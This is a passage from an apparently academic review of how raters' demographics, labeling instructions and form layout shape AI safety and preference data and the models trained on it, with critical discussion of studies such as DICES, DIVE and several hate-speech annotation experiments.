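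When the test contained new texts but raters from the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the rater's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number brought no substantial further gain. When the raters were new, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains were largest for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, so the model had been using the demographic description to identify individual raters.

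This is good evidence that the model learned about individuals, but weaker evidence that there was nothing to learn about groups. With only 104 people, some of them held out for testing, the model had few examples of each combination of age, gender, race and education.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared demographics with two richer descriptions of a person. One was a set of the person's past ratings. The other was a value profile, a short text in which a language model describes the values that those ratings seem to reflect, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, to predict ratings from each description and tested it on people it had not seen in training. They measured a description's usefulness by how much it reduced the average prediction penalty:

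usable information = average of −ln p without the description − average of −ln p with it,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. If a description raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.51, a gain of 0.18.

Past ratings were the most informative on the four large datasets, which included DICES-990. The best value profiles kept more than 70% of that information. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinion, where party and ideology were highly predictive. Group effects therefore depend on the question, and may be weak in a study of chatbot safety even if they would be strong in a study of views on taxation or immigration.

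Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into clusters with similar value profiles. On DICES-990, two clusters retained 60% of the usable information. Raters in one cluster tolerated offensive language and defined toxicity narrowly, while raters in the other reacted strongly to negativity and potential harm. When they used four clusters, each had a similar mix of demographic groups. But in the political survey, the clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, even though the method had no access to demographics.

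The comparison favors past ratings in one respect, because they reflect a person's rating habits as well as their values. Someone who answers "Yes" whenever in doubt will probably do so again, and a model can predict this without any information about what that person finds harmful.

### Small group differences in large pools

A rater characteristic can predict individual answers poorly and still affect a trained model. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another would call a reply unsafe. If the groups are the same size, knowing a rater's group raises the accuracy of guessing their answer only from 50% to 55%. But if a developer hires thousands of raters from one group and uses the majority label, the reply will be labeled safe if they come from the first group and unsafe if they come from the second. Individual differences average out in a large pool, but the difference between groups remains.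 In a small pool, or where only one person labels each item, the choice of individuals can matter more than the choice of group.

DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, has enough raters to show small group differences more clearly than DICES-350. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, divided 637 raters into 30 groups by gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of the 1,000 images, each shown with its prompt, and each group as a whole rated nearly all of them. Each ethnicity had about 127 raters, so chance differences between individuals distort comparisons between ethnicities less than half as much as in DICES-350.

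The differences were real but modest. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, women gave a higher score than men with probability 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The largest ethnic gap was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57. If scores followed a bell curve in each group, 0.57 would correspond to a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and race would account for only about 1.5% of the variation in the two groups' combined scores.

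Rastogi and colleagues also simulated panels of five to see whether such differences changed verdicts. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 6%) that panels of everyone else usually passed. The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers had favored images that earlier raters had disagreed on.

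Groups also differ in their general preferences between chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study of 28 models with 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models and chose the better one or declared a tie. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

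These shifts are harder to interpret than the differences in DIVE. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in preference could move a model several places. Participants also chose their own topics, as in PRISM, so the age groups may have differed in their topics as well as their preferences.

The statistical model behind the rankings has terms for age, ethnicity and politics but none for the individual participant, even though people could take part more than once. One person's repeated choices therefore count as independent evidence about that person's groups, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are. A follow-up in which every age group judged the same saved conversations, and whose model included a term for each participant, would address both problems.

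## One experiment with US and German raters and seven models

The DICES studies compare groups' judgments, and the models trained on those judgments only predict ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on different groups' feedback and compared what the models wrote. In the notation v(b, g, r), they gave every rater the same definitions (g), varied the rater group (r) and repeated each comparison on seven models (b).

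### What the participants rated

The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific: 563 in the United States, 525 in Germany and seven who did not give a country. Together they judged 1,761 items, each a prompt with one answer. The researchers took gender-related prompts from collections designed to provoke chatbots or test them for bias. One item pairs a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid with an answer that accepts the premise and blames their upbringing. Group differences on material like this may not hold for ordinary requests or for other contested subjects such as taxation.

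Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small chat model without safety filtering, generated all the answers. To get different perspectives, the researchers prompted it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality, or gave it no such instruction. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that a model can't learn the range of human preferences from preference data when the candidate answers are too alike, so this variety is useful.

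Participants used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to rate each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical gender bias, and helpfulness. The definitions were short. Toxicity meant rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or attacks on cultural, racial or gender groups. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions. Participants taking the German survey read translations of the items and definitions.

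Each participant rated five items drawn at random, which gave 5,475 ratings of each quality, or about 3.1 per item. Participants disagreed by at least one point on about 85% of items.

### How far the groups' items overlapped

Each participant saw five items drawn from the same set of 1,761, so the design is not crossed like that of DICES-350. Ali and colleagues' statement that all participants saw the same set of items is therefore imprecise.

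The overlap between two groups depends on the groups' sizes. For example, 12.6% of participants were Black, so the chance that an item with 3.1 raters had at least one Black rater is 1 − (1 − 0.126)^3.1, or about 34%. The researchers used the same number of ratings for both sides of each comparison, which means they used only some of the larger group's ratings. The table estimates the overlap on the assumption that they chose these ratings at random.

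| Comparison | People in the smaller group | Their ratings of each quality | Items they covered | Share of those items also in the other group's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 510 men | 2,550 | 86% | 83% |
| Liberals and conservatives | 208 conservatives | 1,040 | 48% | 39% |
| White and Black participants | 138 Black participants | 690 | 34% | 26% |

Random assignment makes up for much of the missing overlap because, unlike in PRISM, the two groups' items differ only by chance. If item toxicity has a standard deviation of one point, differences between the items would typically move the averages of two random sets of 690 ratings only about 0.05 points apart. Chance could have a larger effect on a model trained on so few examples, since a handful of striking answers might influence what it learns.

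### From ratings to training pairs

Participants rated answers one at a time, so the researchers had to build the pairs that DPO requires. The paper's supplement defines the accepted answer as the one participants rated higher on the quality in question and the rejected answer as the one they rated lower. For toxicity, the accepted answer has to be the one rated lower.

The two ratings must rarely have come from the same person. Even if the pool had contained all five versions of every prompt, only about 25 of the 1,095 participants would have received two answers to the same prompt. A training pair built from participants' ratings therefore usually combines two people's standards. If a strict man rates a mild answer 3 for toxicity and a lenient man rates an offensive one 2, the pair teaches the model to prefer the offensive answer. Such errors make the training data noisier, but they need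 not favor either group.

DPO uses only which answer in a pair was rated higher, so a pair rated 5 and 1 has the same effect as a pair rated 4 and 3.

The seven models were existing chat models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Nearly all were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their refusal training or left it out. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the answers the models wrote after training. It rated toxicity on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 but gave only a yes or no for emotional awareness. A difference of 0.05 in emotional awareness therefore means that about five more answers in every 100 got a yes.

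### Differences in ratings and in trained models

The researchers first estimated how raters' country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity were each related to their ratings, holding the other traits constant. They then trained models on ratings from the groups that differed in this analysis.

| Comparison | Quality | Odds of a higher rating | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
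| Men relative to women | Toxicity | 0.82 | +0.035 |
| Conservatives relative to liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | −0.049 |
| Black relative to White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | −0.046 |

The paper's summary reports the first odds ratio, 0.82, as men rating answers 18% less toxic, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, that ratio would imply that about 35% of men did. Likewise, if half of liberals found an answer emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would, and if half of White participants did, about 59% of Black participants would.

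The raters' country had no significant effect on ratings of any of the five qualities. This similarity is hard to interpret because the German participants read translations, and a translation effect could have canceled out a cultural difference. Ali and colleagues did not train separate American and German models.

The three differences between the trained models are averages over all seven models, and all are statistically significant. The models differed significantly only in the quality they were trained on. Those trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Those trained on liberals' and conservatives' emotional awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.50), and neither did those trained on White and Black raters' emotional awareness ratings (p = 0.88).

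Toxicity and emotional awareness are still related. Training on all raters' toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as the 0.083 gained from training on emotional awareness ratings. Training on emotional awareness ratings also reduced toxicity by about 0.146. With either set of ratings, the models probably learned mostly to avoid nasty answers in general.

### Higher ratings and lower scores

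Men saw less toxicity in the answers, and the models trained on their ratings produced more of it, which seems intuitive. The other two results seem counterintuitive. Conservative and Black participants found the answers more emotionally aware, but the models trained on their feedback scored lower on emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues link the Black participants' ratings to research suggesting that Black Americans attend more closely to emotional nuance, which makes the lower score more surprising.

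In all three comparisons, the group that rated the original answers more generously produced the models that GPT-4o-mini judged more harshly. Lower standards among the generous raters might explain this, but only if they affected some answers more than others, because DPO is unaffected by generosity that applies equally to every answer. For example, if liberals give an attentive answer 4 and a curt one 2, while conservatives give them 5 and 3, both groups prefer the attentive answer and produce the same training pair.

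Generosity could still matter if it produced ties. Someone who gives both answers a 5 expresses no preference between them, so a generous group might provide fewer useful pairs and change the model less, but the toxicity results are evidence against this. In the models trained on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings, toxicity fell by about 1.8 times as much as emotional awareness rose. If conservative feedback had trained the models less effectively, a gap of 0.049 in emotional awareness should have come with a gap of nearly 0.09 in toxicity. The gender comparison detected a toxicity gap less than half that size, yet the liberal and conservative models did not differ significantly in toxicity. This argument is rough, because toxicity might fall early in training and emotional awareness rise later. The same reasoning applies to the Black and White models.

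Noisy ratings don't explain the pattern well either. Conservatives agreed with each other less than liberals did (0.33 versus 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement), which could have weakened their feedback. But Black participants agreed with each other more than White participants did (0.44 versus 0.35). These figures are for toxicity, so agreement on emotional awareness may have differed.

A more promising explanation is that the groups ranked the answers differently and GPT-4o-mini's ranking was closer to the liberal and White participants' rankings. For example, conservatives may have found answers written in the voice of a Republican voter more considerate than liberals did. Training on conservatives' ratings would then make a model more likely to write in that style, which GPT-4o-mini might rate lower for emotional awareness. Comparing the groups' ratings separately for each of the five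 instructions could test this.

Ali and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini against two human experts, who agreed with it about 85% of the time on 50 answers. This suggests that it made few gross errors, but the experts may have used a similar standard of emotional awareness. A better test would ask new conservative and liberal raters to judge answers from both the conservative-trained and liberal-trained models. If conservatives found the conservative-trained models more emotionally aware, those models would have learned their raters' preferences and received low scores because GPT-4o-mini applied a different standard. The paper describes the higher scores of the liberal and White models as improvements, but they are improvements only by GPT-4o-mini's standard.

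The makeup of the groups may also contribute. The odds ratios compare people who are alike in country, age, gender and the other recorded traits. The researchers equalized the number of ratings in the training sets, which does not balance those traits. If most of the Black participants lived in the United States, for example, most of them would have given feedback on English text, while the White participants' feedback would have come from both countries. The rating difference and the model difference would then come from somewhat different comparisons and could differ in sign.

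### Combining ratings and changing the scale

Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the toxicity ratings, using ratings from participants in all groups. The table shows the average change in toxicity relative to the untuned models. The rating counts are the numbers left before forming training pairs, and the count for full consensus is estimated from the overall rate of disagreement.

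| Treatment of the ratings | Ratings left | Change from untuned models | Shortfall compared with keeping everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, five-point scale | 5,475 | −0.242 | none |
| Average for each item | 1,761 | −0.229 | 0.013 |
| Majority vote for each item | 1,761 | −0.158 | 0.084 |
| One person's rating for each item | 1,761 | −0.146 | 0.096 |
| Full consensus only | about 260 | −0.039 | 0.203 |
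| Keep all, three-point scale | 5,475 | −0.225 | 0.017 |
| Binary scale, neutral ratings dropped | fewer than 5,475 | −0.198 | 0.044 |

The gender difference of 0.035 is a difference between two trained models, so it can be fairly compared with the last column of the table, which also gives differences between trained models. The gender effect is a little smaller than the effect of switching to a binary scale, less than half the effect of majority voting and about a sixth of the effect of requiring consensus. The figure of −0.242 compares a trained model with an untrained one, so it includes everything that training did. It is about seven times the size of the gender difference, but this doesn't show that technical choices matter seven times as much as who the raters are.

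The paper's percentages can lead readers to make the same mistake. Its claim that keeping all ratings is 53% more effective than majority voting comes from dividing 0.242 by 0.158, but the paper reports the group effects in points.

The researchers tested scales and voting rules only on toxicity, so those results can't be compared with the political and ethnic effects, which concern emotional awareness. However, they also compared two training algorithms on both qualities at once. DPO raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers and reinforces those that earn more than the average reward, raised it by 0.029. The difference of 0.055 is about the same size as the political and ethnic differences, so the choice of raters affected emotional awareness about as much as the choice of algorithm did.

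Ali and colleagues conclude from the experiment on combining ratings that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because requiring consensus removed about 85% of the items and left those models with far less to learn from. The researchers could have separated the effect of requiring consensus from the effect of having less data by training another set of models on 260 randomly chosen items.

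With two or three raters and a five-point scale, majority voting often produces no majority, as when three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5. The researchers broke such ties at random, which amounts to picking one person's rating and helps explain why the two methods gave such similar results. A majority vote among 50 raters would be much more stable and might perform better.

The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative, because both leave one rating per item. Averaging did better by 0.071 and nearly matched the full set of ratings with a third as many ratings. This suggests that using every rater's opinion helps, and that condensing those opinions into one number does little harm. Averaging still removes minority views from the training data, because a divided group can have the same average as a group whose members all gave middling ratings.

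The scale experiment also changed more than one thing. Participants used only the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their ratings to the shorter scales afterward. Going from five points to three merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", which worsened the result by 0.017. Going from three to two discarded the neutral ratings and worsened it by another 0.027. More than half of the apparent disadvantage of a binary scale therefore appeared at the step that discarded data. Developers who ask a yes-or-no question from the start would not lose those ratings, although some people who would have answered "neutral" might answer more or less at random.

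### Seven models but one set of raters

Repeating the experiment on seven models protects against a result that depends on the quirks of one model, but not against one that depends on the quirks of the raters, because all seven were trained on the same people's ratings. If the 138 Black participants happened to include several with unusual ideas about emotional awareness, every model trained on their ratings would pick up those ideas. The pooling method accounts for variation within and between models, so the resulting p-values of 0.001 to 0.010 are little evidence of whether another sample of Black, conservative or male raters would produce the same effect.

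This matters because people within each group often disagreed. All the agreement figures for toxicity lie between 0.33 and 0.44, so the results could depend substantially on which members of a group took part. Matching the number of ratings also leaves the number of people unequal. If the researchers drew 690 ratings at random from those of the 748 White participants, the sample would include about 480 people, compared with 138 in the other group, so individual differences among White participants would average out more fully.

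The gender comparison is the most likely of the three to hold up in a test with shuffled group labels, because it has the most raters and the greatest overlap in items. The political and ethnic differences are larger relative to the gains from training, at more than half of the 0.083 gain in emotional awareness, but they are based on fewer raters.

As with DICES, a difference that remained could still be due to something correlated with the named trait, such as religion or education. That may not matter to a developer choosing between two existing rater pools, who would be hiring people with all their traits, but it matters for the claim that politics or ethnicity itself changed the models.

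## Changing the labeling instructions while raters are assigned at random

The experiments described so far changed who the raters were. The effect of instructions is easier to isolate, because researchers can assign instructions to raters at random. Several teams have run such experiments, mostly on hate speech. Some only collected labels and others also trained small classifiers on them, but none trained a chat model.

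### Descriptive and prescriptive labeling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two purposes of labeling instructions. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own views, which a sociologist would need to study what people in Britain find hateful. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to apply one written standard, whatever they think of it, which a social media company would need for a model that enforces its content policy. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) applies the distinction to existing hate speech datasets and argues that most should ideally be prescriptive, because they are meant for training classifiers, which need consistent labels.

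The choice of instructions changes what disagreement between raters means. When raters give their own opinions, two people who disagree may both have answered correctly, and the researcher can't easily tell a minority opinion from a careless answer. A majority vote discards the differences that the labels were supposed to record. Under a prescriptive approach, disagreement suggests that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the researcher can correct either problem. But guidelines are hard to write and learn, and no set of rules covers every post. The guidelines that a whistleblower leaked from Facebook in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

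Many datasets fall in between. PRISM is descriptive, since its participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, but the dataset from Ali and colleagues is harder to classify. They gave participants short definitions of toxicity and emotional awareness but left a lot to personal judgment. Röttger and colleagues sorted 11 datasets of abusive language and found two that fit neither approach. In one of the two, raters received a brief definition of hate speech that depended partly on the writer's intent, which they had to guess.

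### Sixty raters and 200 posts

Röttger and colleagues illustrated the distinction with an experiment. They recruited 60 people in the United Kingdom through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful. The researchers took the posts from an older collection in which three people had labeled each one, and chose only those on which the three had split two to one.

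The opinion group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and told to disregard what other people might think. The guidelines group was asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", told to set personal feelings aside, and given a link to detailed criteria. A control group was asked the same question as the guidelines group, but with only a short definition that a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one.

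| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if raters had handed out the same mix of labels at random. Chance agreement is high when one label is much more common than the other. Working backward from the opinion group's figures gives a P_e of about 0.67, so agreement of 73.9% covers only a fifth of the distance from chance to perfection. In the guidelines group, P_e was about 0.71, and agreement of 93.7% covers more than three quarters of the distance.

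The control group helps show whether the higher agreement came from the detailed criteria or from the impersonal question. People who read that question with a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. People with little guidance apparently fall back on their own views. However, the control group's prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, also lacks the request to set personal feelings aside, so the guidelines group differed from it in both the criteria and that request. The detailed criteria are the likelier cause of the higher agreement, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

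Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, had already tested a short definition on German tweets about refugees. They randomly assigned 56 people to take a survey with or without Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Agreement was very low throughout, between 0.18 and 0.29 on a scale similar to kappa's, and the definition did not consistently raise it. But people who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not. They also nearly always gave the same answer when asked whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it. A short definition can therefore change the average answer a great deal without consistently raising agreement, and a study that measured only agreement would miss that effect.

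It is less clear which features of detailed guidelines raise agreement. In a pilot with 24 people, *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) compared a yes-or-no question based on the definition in Malta's criminal code with a scheme that broke the judgment into steps, such as whether a comment was negative and whether it targeted a minority. Kappa was 0.54 with the legal definition and 0.69 with the steps. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked people to mark the important words in movie reviews. Agreement was highest when a precise rule told them to mark a word if removing it would make the reader less confident about the reviewer's opinion. Adding worked examples to a vague instruction did not help. Most of these patterns disappeared with a second set of texts, where agreement was generally higher.

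### Agreement and correctness

A kappa of 0.78 means the raters applied much the same standard. Because the raters who read the guidelines were chosen at random, it is also good evidence that the standard came from the guidelines. It is not evidence that the standard is right, because kappa is calculated only from the raters' labels, without comparing them to correct ones.

Suppose one set of guidelines lists refugees as a protected group and another leaves them out. Raters can follow either set equally well, and both might produce a kappa of 0.78. But the labels would differ on abusive posts about refugees, and a classifier trained under the narrower guidelines would learn to let those posts through. Raters would also agree almost perfectly under a rule that every post with an exclamation mark is hateful, so high agreement doesn't show that guidelines identify hateful posts correctly.

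High agreement doesn't prove that raters followed the guidelines as intended, since 20 people can misread a sentence in the same way. Comparing their labels with those of the people who wrote the guidelines would test whether they did. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that prescriptive labeling encodes one chosen belief, and they warn that this choice can neglect minority views. They see an advantage in writing the belief down, because outsiders can then read and dispute it. Outsiders can't do either when a company keeps its guidelines private, as most of the developers in Chalkidis's survey did.

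The raters in the opinion group did what the question asked, so their kappa of 0.20 is not a sign of poor work. They disagreed partly because the researchers had picked posts that earlier raters disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues note that people can agree very well on clear cases with minimal guidelines, so detailed guidelines would probably make less difference to agreement on a random sample of posts.

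### Five forms with the same rules

Unlike Röttger and colleagues, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) trained models in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They varied the layout of the labeling form, which many people wouldn't consider an instruction. They randomly assigned 917 Prolific users in the United States to five versions of the form. Everyone read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and then labeled up to 50 tweets. For each version, the researchers collected labels from three people on each of 3,000 tweets. They then fine-tuned BERT separately on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets, repeating the training ten times, and tested the classifiers on the other 750.

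| Form | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech | Classifier's balanced accuracy, offensive | Classifier's balanced accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
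| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on positive and negative examples, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The scores in the table use test labels from all five forms.

The share of offensive labels varied by 7.4 percentage points between forms, and the share of hate speech labels by 6.7. If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 20 points, two random groups of about 180 raters would typically differ by about 2 points, so gaps of 7 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller ones could be. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point gap in hate speech labels between the two tweet-by-tweet forms as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with only about 180 raters in each group.

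The one-screen form produced the fewest hate speech labels and the fewest offensive language labels. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may have ticked one box and moved on. Since the hate speech box came first, this could explain the missing offensive language labels, but not why hate speech labels were also rare. They also suggest that seeing both options together made people concentrate on the distinction between them. The tutorial may have encouraged this, because it defined offensive language as language that does not qualify as hate speech, although it then said that some tweets contain both. Someone who saw the two boxes side by side could reasonably have treated them as alternatives. A one-screen form with the boxes reversed would have helped test the effect of order, and the researchers say they should have included one.

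The effect on the classifiers was smaller. Balanced accuracy varied by 3.0 points for offensive language and 2.3 for hate speech. The ten training runs average out randomness in training but not the choice of annotators, so some of this variation may come from who happened to use each form. Classifiers also did no better on test labels from the form they had trained on. They should have done better if they had learned a clearly different standard from each form.

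Agreement between the classifiers gives a more sensitive comparison. On offensive language, the four classifiers trained on the multi-screen forms agreed closely with each other, at 0.86 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), but only at 0.68 to 0.75 with the one-screen classifier. Each of the four was trained on different people's labels, so the choice of people alone probably doesn't explain why the one-screen classifier agreed less with the others. On hate speech, agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and no form differed from the rest in this way. The majority labels for hate speech had agreed much less, at 0.48 to 0.60, so training seems to have averaged out a good deal of individual disagreement.

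*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2026), a set of course slides by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, reports that changing only the form in this experiment raised balanced accuracy by about two points. The gain is modest, but it is a reason to keep the layout fixed when comparing guidelines, because a difference of a few points could otherwise be due to the position of a checkbox.

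### Labeling features and judging violations

Röttger and colleagues call a label "descriptive" when it records a rater's personal opinion, but Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, use the word for a label that records a factual feature of an item, such as whether a dog is large. They contrast this with a "normative" label, for which the rater reads a rule and judges whether the item breaks it. "Feature labels" and "violation labels" are clearer names for the two.

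The researchers invented four codes of conduct, each with three prohibited features. An item broke the code if it had any of them.

| Setting | Items | Prohibited features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photos of people in various outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal | Photos of food | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
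| Pet | Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comment | Comments from online forums | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language |

Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people labeled each item in each condition. In the feature condition, people answered a yes-or-no question about each of the three features without seeing the code. If a person answered yes to any question, the researchers counted that person's label as a violation. In the violation condition, people read the code, decided whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their decision. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

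Feature labels implied more violations than direct judgments did in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points on average for meals and dogs and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments. A 20-point gap can reverse a majority verdict. For example, the feature labels of 60% of raters might imply that a meal breaks the code, while only 40% of raters who judge the meal directly say that it does.

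Some of the gap could be due to how the researchers combined the answers, since one "yes" was enough, as with the safety ratings in DICES. But this can't easily explain why, for 11 of the 12 features, people in the violation condition were less likely to say that the feature was present at all. Their verdicts may have influenced those answers, although in a smaller check, asking about the features before rather than after the verdict made no significant difference to the verdicts.

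The gap would probably be smaller for a random sample of clothes or comments, because the researchers chose items in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present.

The comments, the only text in the study, provide the weakest evidence. Only 3.5% of them received significantly different labels in the two conditions, compared with 37.8% of meals. The researchers used a 5% significance threshold, so chance alone could produce the 3.5%. With 20 people on each side, the test would also miss most gaps of a few points on a single comment. The average over all 2,000 comments is more reliable, and it did differ significantly between the conditions.

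### Why people found fewer violations

One possible explanation is that people who saw the code knew more about the situation. A person who is asked whether an outfit shows a lot of skin may picture a beach, while someone applying a dress code pictures an office. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this with a third condition, in which people answered the same feature questions but were also told the purpose of the questions. That purpose was to evaluate whether an outfit was suitable for an office or school, or whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space.

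Even with the added context, the feature labels still differed significantly from the violation labels on average. For meals and dogs, which had the largest gaps, the context made no significant difference to the feature labels (p = 0.22 and p = 0.08). The share of comments with significantly different feature and violation labels rose from about 4% to 10%, when it should have fallen if ignorance of the setting explained the gap. These results are good evidence that such ignorance was not the main cause, but they do not show whether the cause was reading the code itself or having to pass judgment.

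Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer accuses someone of breaking a rule. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a person thinks that a dog counts as large with probability p, and assigns a cost c_f to a false accusation and c_m to a missed violation. Calling the dog a violation is then the better choice if

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m).

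If both errors matter equally, the threshold is 0.5, and someone who is 60% sure that the dog is large will answer "yes". If a false accusation matters twice as much, the threshold rises to 0.67, and the same person will answer "no" even though they are still 60% sure.

This fits the finding that differences were more common on disputed items. Among meals on which at least 20% of people's feature labels disagreed with the rest, 63.3% received significantly different labels in the two conditions. But most explanations would predict something similar, because a rater's threshold matters little when a meal is plainly acceptable. A more direct test would vary the consequences of a violation, for example by telling some raters that it leads to a warning and others that it leads to eviction.

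### Models trained on each set of labels

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained some classifiers on the feature labels and others on the violation labels. They used ResNet-50, an image model, for the three sets of photos, and ALBERT, a small language model related to BERT, for the comments. They tested every classifier against the violation labels on held-out items. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate in all four settings and wrongly flagged more items as violations.

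On average, switching from violation labels to feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40% noise to the training labels or removing 50 to 95% of the data. On comments, training ALBERT on violation labels instead of feature labels improved performance by 5.54%. Replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT, while still training on feature labels, improved it by only 2.12%. However, the comment classifiers varied considerably between training runs, and some of their differences in accuracy were not significant in a paired test.

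Accuracy here means agreement with people who judged violations directly, which favors classifiers trained on the same kind of label. This test is appropriate for a developer whose model will decide whether comments break a rule. A developer who only wants to detect obscene language might prefer to test against feature labels, which could reverse the ranking. The false positives are more informative than the accuracy scores because they show that the greater strictness of the feature labels carried over to the classifiers trained on them.

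These results complicate the advice to split a difficult judgment into narrower questions. *Annotating for Hate Speech* used people's answers to such questions to determine whether a comment was hate speech, and agreement among raters rose. Balagopalan and colleagues used a similar procedure, and it changed the verdicts. Anyone who rewrites a form this way should check how often it produces each verdict as well as how well raters agree.

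### What random assignment can and cannot support

When researchers assign raters at random, the difference between the group averages estimates the average effect of the instructions on everyone recruited. Röttger, Ross, Kern and their colleagues all used random assignment. Balagopalan and colleagues came close to it by releasing the tasks for each condition in successive batches and blocking anyone who had worked on one condition from joining another in the same setting. The resulting groups were less alike than random assignment would usually make them. Among people who reported their gender, women made up 56% of the feature group for clothing but only 40% of the violation group. For meals, the imbalance was reversed, at 41% and 53%. Gender is unlikely to explain the difference in labels, because feature labels were stricter in both settings, and the difference remained when the researchers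 controlled for demographics. The instructions probably caused it, but the evidence for this depends partly on such checks.

Each result also applies only to the pool of raters it came from, the r in v(b, g, r). Suppose new guidelines reduce the share of posts that younger people call hateful by 20 percentage points and have no effect on older people. A pool that is 80% young will show a reduction of 16 points, and a pool that is 20% young will show a reduction of 4. Random assignment gives a correct estimate for each pool, but that estimate would be wrong for the other pool.

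The pools in these studies were also unusual. Röttger and colleagues used Mechanical Turk workers in the United Kingdom, Kern and colleagues used Prolific users in the United States, and Balagopalan and colleagues used Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada. Eckman and colleagues cite research showing that such workers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population and to have lower incomes. Balagopalan and colleagues also required an approval rating above 98%, meaning that earlier clients had accepted nearly all of a worker's output. These workers may follow instructions more closely than most people, so the study may overstate how much instructions matter for other raters.

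An experiment with one pool of raters also can't show whether the instructions or the raters influence a model more. The detailed guidelines brought 20 people in the United Kingdom close to agreement, but 20 people in India might read the same guidelines, agree just as closely with each other and label different posts as hateful. To find out, researchers would have to give each version of the instructions to raters from both countries.

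## Judging the same answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness

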